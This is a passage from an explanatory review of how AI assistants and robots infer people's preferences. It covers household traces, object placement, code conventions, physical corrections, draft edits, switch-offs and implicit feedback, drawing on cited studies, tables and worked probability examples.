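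The assumed length of the past matters more. If the algorithm assumes that Alice has taken only one or two actions, it learns little because almost any goal could explain them. If it assumes too long a past, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it gets worse at learning what to do, because two apples picked over a year, rather than in ten minutes, suggest that Alice has little interest in apples.

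People want some things that they did nothing to bring about. Everyone wants oxygen in the air, but no human effort put it there, so the algorithm would not detect that preference. Shah and colleagues expect this limitation to matter little for household robots and more for AI systems that can make larger changes.

### Simulating backwards with neural networks

The original algorithm goes through every possible past, which is practical only in a very small world. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to sample likely pasts instead. One network estimates which action came just before a given situation, and another estimates what the situation was before that action. The program alternates between them to work backwards from the present, one step at a time.

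Each round of learning has three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from the present state and add up the features along the way.
2. From the point this reaches, simulate forwards a person who has the reward function currently guessed, and add up the features again.
3. Raise the weights of features that were more common in the backward run, and lower the weights of those that were more common in the forward run.

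Suppose the current guess is that Alice likes broken vases. The backward run starts from an intact vase, so the vase is intact throughout. In the forward run, the simulated Alice smashes it. The mismatch lowers the weight on broken vases, and learning stops when the two runs agree. Another network learns the features from examples of simulated movement, so nobody has to list them by hand.

With the features supplied, the new method succeeded in every small room where the old one had. Lindner and colleagues then tried it on simulated bodies: a pole to balance, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. They trained a policy on a known reward function, took a few single moments from its behaviour, and tested how well each method could recover the behaviour from them. The table shows the average score with ten moments. The simple rule is to stay close to the average of the moments supplied.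 The imitation method is also given the action taken at each moment.

| Task | Original policy | Simulating the past | Simple rule | Imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 813 |
| Hopper, run continues after a fall | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

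The simple rule does better than the full method on three of the five tasks. A snapshot in these simulations includes the speed and position of every joint, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already nearly describes running. Reconstructing the past helps more when the snapshot shows less of the desired behaviour. From one snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, the full method learned to balance fairly well, with occasional falls, while the simple rule did not learn anything resembling this.

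The simulated past was at most ten steps long, because errors in the backward networks build up. Ten steps are enough to work out how a cheetah got onto one leg, but far too few to explain how a kitchen reached its current state.

Lindner and colleagues also describe a problem that faster computation would not solve. In their example, Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it. A human model that contains only Bob and his room leads to the conclusion that he had plenty of time to tidy, so he must like the mess. But Bob was choosing between tidying and everything else he had to do that week, and the room contains no record of those other tasks.

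### How people read physical traces

People make inferences like these without special training. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 people 23 pictures of a room with a small pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. Each room had up to three doors and possible destinations in three corners. Participants judged which corner the person who dropped the crumbs had been heading for and, if there was more than one door, which one that person had used to enter.

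The researchers' model simulates walks from each door to each corner, with efficient walks much more likely than inefficient ones. It keeps the walks that pass through the crumbs and gives more weight to shorter ones, because crumbs could fall anywhere along a walk. A pile at one particular spot is therefore twice as likely on a walk of five squares as on a walk of ten. The model's probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.94. A statistical rule based on distances and the number of doors reached only 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to those answers.

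Another 40 people drew the route they thought the walker had taken. The share of drawn routes that ended in each corner or started at each door correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgements. This is good evidence that people work out the goal by imagining the walk, or at least that the goals they infer are consistent with the routes they imagine.

A third group of 40 saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. An assistant in a shared flat faces the same problem. People's judgments matched the model's predictions less closely in this task, with a correlation of 0.76, and the margin of error was wide because there were only 15 pictures. The correlation for the distance rule was only 0.19.

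Nobody had actually walked through the rooms, so there was no right answer to check the participants or the model against. The researchers also told participants in the first experiment that the walker went straight to one goal, which leaves out much of what people do in a kitchen.

The crumb model is slow because most of the walks it simulates miss the crumbs. It needed more than 300,000 walks per goal in a room of 49 squares. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, cut this to ten with a technique from computer graphics. Programs that draw realistic scenes trace rays of light backwards from the camera, since most rays that leave a lamp never reach it. Similarly, the new method starts from the person's position in a snapshot, traces possible pasts backwards and possible futures forwards, and joins them. It works when the snapshot shows someone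 halfway through a task, and it doesn't require knowing how long they have been doing it.

In one test, someone was stacking letter blocks to spell a word when a fire alarm made them leave. From the blocks on the table, the method estimated which word they had in mind and which blocks they had touched. Its estimates correlated well with the judgements of 200 people across this and two other kinds of puzzle. Compared with its own answer after 1,000 samples, the method with only ten samples misplaced about 5% of the probability in a simple room with an unknown starting point, and 36% in the block puzzle.

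All of these methods assume that a person left the trace. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in *Traces of Our Past*, review evidence that people from infancy associate order with a person's involvement, sometimes too readily. This tendency weakens or reverses when something like gravity could have produced the order. For example, a row of apples at the bottom of a sloping shelf does not mean that Alice likes them that way, because they could have rolled there. People also take small mistakes as signs that a person was involved, and can spot a slightly crooked tower of blocks faster than a perfect one.

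People leave some traces as messages to others. A coat on a chair doesn't stop anyone from sitting there, but people understand that its owner is saving the seat. If Alice leaves an empty milk carton in front of the fridge to show that the milk has run out, an assistant that considers only how she likes her kitchen to look will wrongly conclude that she likes cartons on the floor.

### Where a person's things belong

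A household assistant needs to know where to put the shopping. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) introduces a test of this called PARSEC. The researchers asked 72 people to arrange household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves. Each person arranged six sets of objects in the same piece of furniture, which gave 432 arrangements. The researchers then removed some or all of the objects from one arrangement, and each program had to put them back where that person had put them.

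A program could use both the person's past arrangements and the objects still on the shelves as evidence of what they want.

| Program | Evidence it uses | How it works | Objects placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Past and present | Language model | 59% |
| APRICOT, without asking questions | Past and present | Language model | 53% |
| TidyBot | One past arrangement | Language model | 44% |
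| ConSOR | Present | Neural network trained on the task | 37% |
| CF+ | Past and present | Statistical model trained on the task | 23% |

Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that combining the two kinds of evidence works better than relying on one. Their results support this less firmly than the top rankings suggest. TidyBot had only one past arrangement to work from, while the two leading programs had five, and ConSOR had no language model to supply general knowledge about where people keep things. CF+ used both kinds of evidence and still came last, which the researchers attribute partly to having little training data for each piece of furniture. A clean test would give the same program only past arrangements, then only the present one, then both.

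The researchers also had 108 online raters look at a person's past arrangements and judge the programs' arrangements. For furniture with different kinds of surface, such as a fridge with shelves and drawers, 61% of raters thought ContextSortLM matched the person's preferences perfectly, compared with 7% for APRICOT. For identical shelves, APRICOT was slightly ahead. When raters ranked the programs, few of the differences were statistically significant, so several arrangements may be acceptable even when only one matches the person's own. The raters were strangers, however, and Alice may accept fewer arrangements of her own fridge than they would.

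ContextSortLM is easily misled by stray objects. If someone once left a coffee mug in the fridge, it may infer that mugs belong there. A noisily rational model would treat that mug as a likely slip if the other arrangements had mugs in the cupboard. A model could also make the opposite mistake and treat a deliberate placement as a slip, because real people are less consistent than the invented householders in earlier tests and often have more than one acceptable place for the same thing.

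Other people's arrangements are a poor guide for an assistant working out where a particular person wants things kept. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 63 people arranged the same objects in a simulated kitchen and living room. On average, two people had in common 27% of all the different placements they made between them, so if each arranged ten objects, they would agree on about four. Agreement was higher in the kitchen (33%) than in the living room (22%).

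Fashae and colleagues also asked people about their reasons for putting an object in a particular spot, and tested four reasons: it fits well there, it is easy to reach for everyday use, it belongs with the things around it, or most people would look for it there. People gave the first two the most weight. Some had other reasons, such as appearance, their own height or other people in the household.

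An assistant needs to know these reasons when something changes. Alice might keep her cup beside the kettle because she makes tea there or because she can't reach the shelf, and the cup's position fits both explanations equally well. If the kettle moves, the cup should move with it in the first case but stay on the counter in the second.

### Conventions in existing code and files

A programming assistant joining a project is in much the same position as the household assistant arriving in the flat. The existing code shows what earlier programmers chose, but usually not why. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how four coding agents, based on Claude and GPT models, use this evidence. They asked the agents to add a feature to a small web application. The feature could be written in two equally correct ways, for instance with identification numbers stored as numbers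 or as text.

With no relevant examples in the project, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 trials. When all six existing files did the opposite, the agents followed the files, again in 359 of 360. In this part of the study, the agents were instructed to follow the project's conventions but weren't told what those were. The result shows that they can recognise a convention, but not whether they would follow it unprompted. Tests on four open-source projects help answer that question, because the agents had no guidance about the choice. They followed the neighbouring code in all 945 usable trials on error handling and in 85% of those on response format.

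The agents gave much more weight to nearby code than to code elsewhere. The new feature dealt with tasks, and the codebase had three files about tasks and three about projects. When the two groups consistently followed different conventions, the agents followed the task files 96% of the time. This is sensible if conventions vary across a codebase, just as how Alice arranges her bathroom is weak evidence of how she wants her kitchen arranged.

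Their treatment of individual files is harder to defend as a way of weighing evidence. One Claude model adopted a naming style in 11 of 15 trials when, of the three task files, only the one that lists tasks used it. When only the other two used it, the model never adopted it. Perhaps it copied the file whose purpose was most like the new one's, but an assistant trying to learn what the programmers preferred would have counted all three.

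Existing code also can't show whether the people who wrote it still want things done that way. When every file conflicted with what the new task required, an example of the new style worked in 38 of 60 trials. A written rule giving the new style priority worked in 59.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, take more care over what counts as a convention. Their system, RepoNorm, collects written rules and also looks for unwritten ones. When it finds a pattern, it proposes a rule and searches the code that the rule should cover for counterexamples. In the Python library Jinja, for example, several functions that reduce a list to a single value return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. RepoNorm first proposed a rule that every function that reduces a list to a single value should do this. It then found that the function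 for adding up a list returns zero, and narrowed the rule to functions that pick one item from the list.

The system also checks whether examples are independent. The Jinja functions for the smallest and largest items share code, so their agreement counts as one choice rather than two. Patterns often spread through copying, without anyone preferring them. If a programmer duplicates a file ten times, an assistant that treats the copies as ten decisions will be far too confident about what the programmer wants.

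When He and colleagues gave three small models the rules that RepoNorm had found, the models' compliance with conventions that the task description left out rose from 52% to 61%, from 50% to 56% and from 43% to 50% on 121 programming tasks. The largest gains were in requirements such as adding tests or updating the list of changes. Projects often write these requirements down, as Jinja does, so the improvement may come more from finding written rules than from inferring unwritten ones. In a sample of the rules that RepoNorm accepted, 86% were correct, and the rest would lead an assistant to do something nobody wanted.

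A person's own files are harder to interpret than a software project, because many of them reflect somebody else's choices. *FileGram* (2026) argues that the files a person writes and edits are much more revealing than those they download, and that an assistant should also use the record of which files they open, create and move. On its test of simulated users, the best existing memory systems reached only 48–50% accuracy.

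Even files written by a person may not be the account holder's work. *HippoCamp* (2026) notes that personal file systems mix traces of the owner, relatives, colleagues and pets, and recommends that an assistant track each of them separately. Lindner and colleagues see the same difficulty in shared rooms, where each person arranges things within limits set by the others. If Alice keeps her cups on the lowest shelf because her flatmate has filled the rest, an assistant that assumes she lives alone will wrongly conclude that she likes low shelves, and will leave the cups there after the flatmate moves out.

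## What can be learned when a person corrects, edits or stops what the assistant did?

By its second week in the flat, the assistant is acting on its guesses, and Alice has begun to correct them. She moves her cup back beside the kettle, pushes the robot's arm down when it carries her tea too high, rewrites an email it drafted to her landlord and, one evening, switches it off. Unlike her walks to the kitchen or the order on her shelves, these are reactions to something the assistant did, so it can identify at least one of the options she was choosing between, namely its own behaviour.

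### Options and what they stand for

Jeon and colleagues treat every such reaction as a noisily rational choice. To interpret it, the assistant has to work out which options the person had (the choice set) and which assistant behaviour each option stands for (the *grounding*). It needs the grounding because a reward function scores the assistant's behaviour, not Alice's act of pressing a switch. In the noisily rational formula, each option then has the value of the behaviour it stands for.

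| Alice's reaction | Her options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two drafts | Either draft | That draft |
| Pushes the robot's arm | A push of any size in any direction | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Hands back an improved version | The original or the improved version | That version |
| Undoes a change | Move the cup back or leave it | The cup by the kettle or in the cupboard |
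| Switches the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or finishes what it was doing |

Jeon and colleagues do not list undone changes, but they fit as a kind of improved version.

The simplest case is a choice between two outputs, because the assistant supplied both options and neither has to be interpreted as representing something else. The choice is evidence only about how the options differ. If two routes both reach the kitchen and only one crosses the rug, Alice's choice shows whether she minds the robot crossing the rug, but not whether she wants the robot in the kitchen.

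Choices can still be better evidence of what people want than their own beliefs about it. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people make 750 comparisons to find out when they want help with drafting. People ranked urgency as most important, but it had almost no bearing on their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions based on their choices were slightly more accurate than predictions based on what they had said (61.3% compared with 57.7%).

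Undoing a change takes effort, unlike picking a draft. In the earlier calculation, the assistant's confidence that Alice likes her cup by the kettle rose from 30% to 54% after she moved it back, but this ignored the effort of moving it. The table includes that effort, with β = 1 and her preferred place still worth 1 more than the other.

| Effort of moving the cup | Confidence in "by the kettle" if she moves it back | Confidence if she leaves it |
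|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 17% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% |

When a correction takes more effort, the assistant learns more about what Alice wants if she makes it and less if she doesn't. At an effort of 2, she will usually leave the cup in the cupboard even if she would rather have it by the kettle.

Praise and blame are hard to interpret because, according to evidence that Jeon and colleagues cite, people judge a robot against what they expected of it. A person who scolds the robot would therefore have preferred the behaviour they expected, which the robot may never have observed. Praise may only mean that the robot made fewer mistakes than usual.

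### A switch-off in numbers

Suppose the robot is about to clean the dining table with a new spray. Continuing is worth +2 if the spray is harmless and −2 if it ruins the wood, while stopping is worth 0. Alice switches the robot off. With β = 1, the two likelihoods are:

P(off | harmful) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 88%

P(off | harmless) = 1 ÷ (1 + e²) ≈ 12%

A switch-off is thus about 7.4 times as likely if the spray is harmful, and the assistant multiplies its odds by that number.

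| Suspicion beforehand | After Alice switches it off | After she watches and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 10% | 45% | 1.5% |

The assistant can still think the spray is probably harmless after Alice has stopped it. If it starts with a 10% suspicion that the spray is harmful, the spray would be harmful on 10 of 100 such occasions, and Alice would stop the assistant on about 9 of them. She would also stop it on about 11 of the 90 occasions when the spray is harmless. So only about 9 of the 20 switch-offs would be warranted.

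The last column applies only if Alice saw the spray and could reach the switch. If she was in the bath, she had no choice to make, and an assistant that assumes she did will mistake her absence for approval.

A switch-off also reveals little about how bad the outcome would have been. If continuing were worth −10, because the spray was about to catch fire, Alice would switch the robot off almost every time instead of 88% of the time. The same 10% suspicion would then rise to 48%, only slightly higher than in the 88% case.

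The grounding also matters when Alice switches the robot off. Whatever the robot did before she pressed the switch is part of both options, so it cancels out, and the switch-off is evidence only about what the robot was going to do next. If the robot has just broken a glass and is about to sweep up the pieces, and Alice switches it off because of the crash, it will wrongly conclude that she objects to sweeping.

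Alice could also have pushed the arm away or told the robot to use water. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of one kind of reaction over another a *meta-choice*, and treat it as further evidence of what the person wants. If Alice switches the robot off when she could have told it to do something else, perhaps no small correction would have been enough. Whether the robot has an incentive to let her switch it off is a separate problem.

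The assistant combines several reactions by multiplying their likelihoods. This assumes the reactions are independent once the reward function is fixed, so if Alice pushes the arm three times because her first two pushes didn't work, the assistant will count one complaint as three. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) notes another limitation, that the robot needs prior information about the tasks the person might have in mind.

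### Pushing a robot arm

Robots that work near people have to respond safely when someone pushes them. The standard response was to give way and then return to the planned path, as if the push had been an accident. If such a robot carries Alice's mug too high, she has to hold its arm down all the way to the table.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong. Researchers had already used corrections to improve a robot's next attempt at a task, but Bajcsy and Losey's robot used them to change how it did the rest of the current task.

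It scores a path by a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height above the table. Each time it feels a push, it goes through four steps:

1. Bend the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, to estimate the path the person wants.
2. Add up the features along the planned path and along the bent one.
3. Adjust each weight in proportion to the difference.
4. Plan a new path with the new weights.

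The third step uses this rule:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on the bent path − feature total on the planned path)

α (alpha) controls how much the robot learns from one push. If the height total is 10 on the planned path and 7 on the bent one, and α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3. The robot then keeps the mug lower after Alice lets go. The rule gives a single best guess instead of a probability for every reward function, because the full calculation would take too long for an arm that is already moving.

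Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or carried it over a laptop. When the robot learned from the corrections, people spent less time and force correcting it than when it simply returned to its original path, and it did the tasks better. They rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the one that didn't learn, but they did not find it any more predictable.

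The researchers chose the correct path and showed it to the participants beforehand. They also gave the robot the two features that mattered. The experiment therefore shows that people can convey an objective by pushing the robot. It doesn't show that the robot could learn a preference of the participants' own, especially one that depends on a feature the robot lacks.

A push also changes things the person didn't mean to change. Someone who pushes a cup towards the table may tilt it, and the robot may then learn to tilt cups. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues tried updating only the weight of the feature the push changed most. Twelve people tested both this rule and one that updated every weight at once. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot learned a more accurate reward function with the one-feature rule. When only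 the height was wrong, the one-feature rule made the robot better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height. The choice of rule made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) accounts for the connections between successive pushes, which earlier methods interpret separately. Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to let the person move the objects instead of the robot. If Alice drags the arm away from her laptop, she also moves it away from the cup beside the laptop, so the robot can't tell which one she was worried about. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the robot repeat the same motion while the person rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable. If Alice moves only the laptop, the robot can attribute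 the correction to the laptop rather than the cup.

In a simulated test with a laptop and a cup, no model the researchers tested could learn from movements of the robot's arm that the laptop was what mattered. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, one model learned this and still applied it when the laptop was in a new position. That model relied on measurements the researchers had designed, such as each object's distance from the robot's hand. Their two more flexible models learned to avoid too wide an area. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is not yet known whether people would find it natural to move the laptop when the robot is at fault.

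The timing of a correction is also evidence of what a person wants, because until then they had chosen not to step in. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm moving objects. They turned each correction into two sets of comparisons. In the first, the corrected path is better than the robot's planned path. In the second, each moment before the correction is slightly worse than the previous one, as if the person were losing patience.

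A model trained on how people corrected the robot was good at inferring their goal. A model trained on when they corrected it was better at forecasting the next correction, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.2. A model trained on both did well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data, but it was not significantly better than the best single model on either task. The researchers did not use these models to control a robot, so they don't know whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

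### Editing a draft

When Alice rewrites the assistant's draft of an email to her landlord, she shows that she prefers her version, but not why. If she deletes "I hope this finds you well", she may dislike the phrase, want shorter emails or be annoyed with the landlord.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write down the likely reason for a user's edits. Its framework, PRELUDE, assumes that each edit results from a hidden preference that can be described in words. Its method, CIPHER, stores a description such as "brief, with bullet points" alongside a numerical summary of the document it came from. For a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. If the user then edits the draft heavily, the model writes a new description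 to explain the edits. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER treats the description it used as confirmed.

In the main test, GPT-4 played the user, with a different hidden preference for each source of documents. It wanted Wikipedia pages as bullet points, for example, and news articles as stories for young children. The table shows how many tokens (words or pieces of words) GPT-4 inserted, deleted or replaced across 200 documents.

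| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, revised after each edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits placed in the prompt (best version) | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference placed in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Learning a single description of the user's preferences for all documents made the summaries worse than learning nothing, because a model that has learned to write for children does badly on Wikipedia notes.

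Less editing doesn't prove that CIPHER found the right preference. The researchers checked whether each description was closer to the true preference for its source than to the preferences for the other sources. For the version that needed the least editing on emails, this was true only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A generally sensible description may be enough to save many edits.

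Gao and colleagues also ran two small tests with people. In the first, seven judges compared CIPHER's summaries with summaries written with past edits in the prompt, and preferred CIPHER's 73% of the time. In the second, three other people edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them rather than their own. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% when the model was given the preference.

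Simulated editors can be poor substitutes for real ones. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), Gröner and Chiou ran a simpler version of this experiment with 30 people, and again with GPT-4o simulating them. With the simulated users, two methods of learning from edits did better than a system without learning after a single edit, then stopped improving. With people, only one method improved over ten summaries, and the eight people who used it had mostly just cut sentences. When the audience was children, summaries edited by people averaged 88 tokens, while those edited by simulated users averaged 157. The system detected that one person had "shortened the summary significantly", but it recorded no lengths and kept writing long summaries.

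The groups were small, and it was difficult to judge who should be in them. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who had left the first summary unchanged, assuming that they weren't taking the task seriously, but some of them may have left it alone because they liked it.

People also leave things in a draft that they would not have written. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit a language model's drafts for tasks where their personal style mattered to them. The edited texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided, although the participants often felt that the result sounded like them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers had to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and their edits were much rarer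 and smaller than the researchers expected. One possible explanation, as in the calculation with the cup, is that a tolerable sentence isn't worth the effort of changing. CIPHER's rule that an unedited draft confirms the preference it was based on is therefore risky with real people.

### Asking for a different answer

Chatbot users seldom edit an answer directly and more often ask for a shorter one or for the missing steps. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) learns from such requests without describing the preference in words.

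While a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, its internal state. UPSHIFT takes the average state during the model's first reply in a conversation and subtracts it from the average state during the last reply, after the user has asked for changes. It then averages these differences over all of that user's conversations:

preference direction = average of (state in the last reply − state in the first reply)

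When the user asks something new, UPSHIFT adds a small multiple of this direction to the model's internal state as it writes. The model itself stays the same, and the prompt doesn't have to include the old conversations.

The averaging is meant to remove whatever is specific to one conversation. Suppose the state had only two numbers, one for how much reasoning a reply shows and one for how much it is about food. Alice's requests change them by +2 and +3 in a conversation about bread, and by +2 and −3 in one about tax. The average is +2 and 0, so her wish for more reasoning remains and the topic cancels out. In a real model, the numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

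Wang and colleagues tested UPSHIFT on the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3. They created 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles and had each hold 60 conversations with each model. Another language model, given the same profile, then compared answers on new topics. The researchers converted its judgments into Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 240-point lead corresponds to winning about 80% of games.

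| Model | Elo without UPSHIFT | Elo with the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1364.0 | 1605.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1341.9 | 1591.8 |

Every setting tested improved on the original model. But both the users and the judge were language models, and the profiles contained facts about people's careers, not about how they like questions answered. If the judge rates a table as the better answer for an accountant, that may reflect a stereotype about accountants that both models learned, rather than what real accountants prefer.

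With UPSHIFT, adding a user's direction was rated about 240 points higher than subtracting it on the smaller model and 282 points higher on the larger with the best setting. A user's own direction also beat other users' directions, but only by 32 to 105 points in a test of just five users. This smaller gap suggests that much of the improvement came from changes that most of the simulated users wanted, although ratings from separate sets of comparisons aren't exactly comparable.

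Alice also can't read or correct a direction the way she could open CIPHER's description and delete "prefers emojis". UPSHIFT also needs access to the model's internal state, so it can't be used with models that people can reach only through a text interface.

### When a lesson should carry over

Alice may move her cup back beside the kettle for different reasons, and the movement looks the same in each case. She may be about to make another tea, so the correction concerns the *task*. She may be on the phone and have put the cup down in the nearest place, so the correction concerns only the *moment*. Or she may have a *lasting preference* for keeping it there.

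The methods differ in how far they extend a lesson, and in what they use to decide where it applies.

| Method | Where the lesson applies | How it limits the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from pushes | The rest of the current task | Updates every weight, or only the one for the feature that changed most |
| Moving objects in the scene | New arrangements of the objects | Keeps the robot's motion the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction |
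| CIPHER | Similar documents | Looks up descriptions from the most similar earlier documents |
| UPSHIFT | Every new answer | Averages over conversations, so that one-off changes tend to cancel out |

A robot that learns a reward function from a correction can apply it more widely than one that only corrects its path. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pushes the robot closer to one table, and it then also moves closer to a second. But Bajcsy and colleagues left open when the robot should use what it has learned in a new task. Identifying the right feature, such as the height of a mug, doesn't answer that question, since a person may want the mug carried low today only because it is full.

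CIPHER can keep preferences for different kinds of document apart if the text shows which kind it is. But emails to Alice's landlord and to her sister about the same broken boiler might look very similar and still need different tones. UPSHIFT, by contrast, can discard a request that Alice made only once, but it has just one direction for each user. If she wants short answers at work and long ones at home, the two may cancel out, and if she uses the assistant mostly at work, she will get short answers everywhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction can't choose between conflicting preferences according to the task. They also cite Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, on the difficulty of applying such directions to other tasks and combining several traits.

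An assistant needs examples in which a preference doesn't apply to learn where it stops. Ngui and colleagues taught their models that a robot should avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup, but not when carrying a closed one. They used equal numbers of open-cup and closed-cup examples, and marked the closed-cup ones as showing no preference. Two of the models then learned almost without error that the laptop doesn't matter when the cup is closed. Alice is unlikely to supply such examples, since she has no reason to correct a robot for something she doesn't mind.

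Repeated corrections help the assistant tell a lasting preference from a passing one. Suppose that after the first correction, the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice always wants her cup by the kettle. If she does, she will move it back nine times out of ten, and if she doesn't, once in ten. A second correction raises the assistant's confidence to 69% and a third to 95%. But to get that evidence, the assistant has to put the cup in the cupboard twice more, and Alice has to take it out each time.

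## How much do follow-up messages, clicks, mouse movements and gaze say about satisfaction?

By the third week, Alice corrects the assistant less often, either because it has improved or because she has stopped bothering. When she asks it about her tax return, reads the answer and closes the laptop, it gets no correction or thumbs-up to learn from.

People rarely rate an assistant's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Asking for ratings more often may not help. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that frequent requests can make people less satisfied.

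*Implicit feedback* is evidence about satisfaction that people give without being asked to rate anything, such as their next message, copying an answer, moving the mouse or frowning. It takes them no effort and is far more plentiful than ratings, but it is hard to interpret. If Alice closes her laptop without replying, she may be satisfied or frustrated. Reactions also depend on the kind of answer. Alice copies a good recipe into her shopping list, but she wouldn't copy a joke however much she liked it.

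### What people write next

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts follow-up messages into five types of feedback taken from earlier research. In the examples here, Alice has asked for a soup recipe.

| Type of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Perfect, thanks" |
| Rephrasing the request | "Give me a recipe for a simple soup" |
| Pointing out a mistake | "That's a stew" |
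| Pointing out a mistake and how to fix it | "That's not vegetarian, use vegetable stock" |
| Asking for something missing | "How long does it simmer?" |

They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then dropped one conversation. The conversations came from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users had mostly come to compare language models, while WildChat users got free use of GPT models in return for sharing their logs. The table shows how many messages contained feedback.

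| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. Fewer than half of the LMSYS conversations reached a third message, and people who had what they wanted had probably left by then, so the feedback doesn't mean that the answers got worse as the conversations went on.

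Nam and colleagues found much less feedback. Their program detected a positive or negative tone in only about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. The results differ largely because the two groups define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues count "How long does it simmer?" as feedback, but its tone is neutral. Alice may ask it because the recipe was incomplete, or only because she has reached the next step.

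Reading thousands of conversations by hand is impractical, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for the feedback. When given short excerpts that all contained feedback, it recognised 81.1% of them. On full conversations, it was right about whether a message contained feedback only 41.6% of the time, which is less often than if it had labelled every message as feedback. It missed almost two thirds of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model could probably do better, since GPT-4o-mini is small and outdated, and two human annotators agreed with each other fairly well.

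Even a perfect reading of people's messages might not show whether they were satisfied, because people don't always say so. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested this on 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer. They scored each program that flagged these messages by its precision, the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Flagging at random would score 17.8%.

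The best program given only the follow-up message scored 33.1%. The same program scored 32.0% when given only the assistant's answer, so the person's reaction added very little. GPT-5.1 scored 26% with the message alone and 20% with both the message and the answer, apparently because it sometimes misclassified a change of topic as displeasure.

Comparing a message with the same person's previous one helped some programs. The score of one that looks for unusual messages rose from 20.0% to 32.8%. For example, a user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop that sells Apple Watches, then wrote only "SHORTER", and the sudden terseness was a better clue than the word itself. The exact scores are uncertain because there were so few conversations, but none of the methods came close to reliable detection.

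### Learning from complaints and praise

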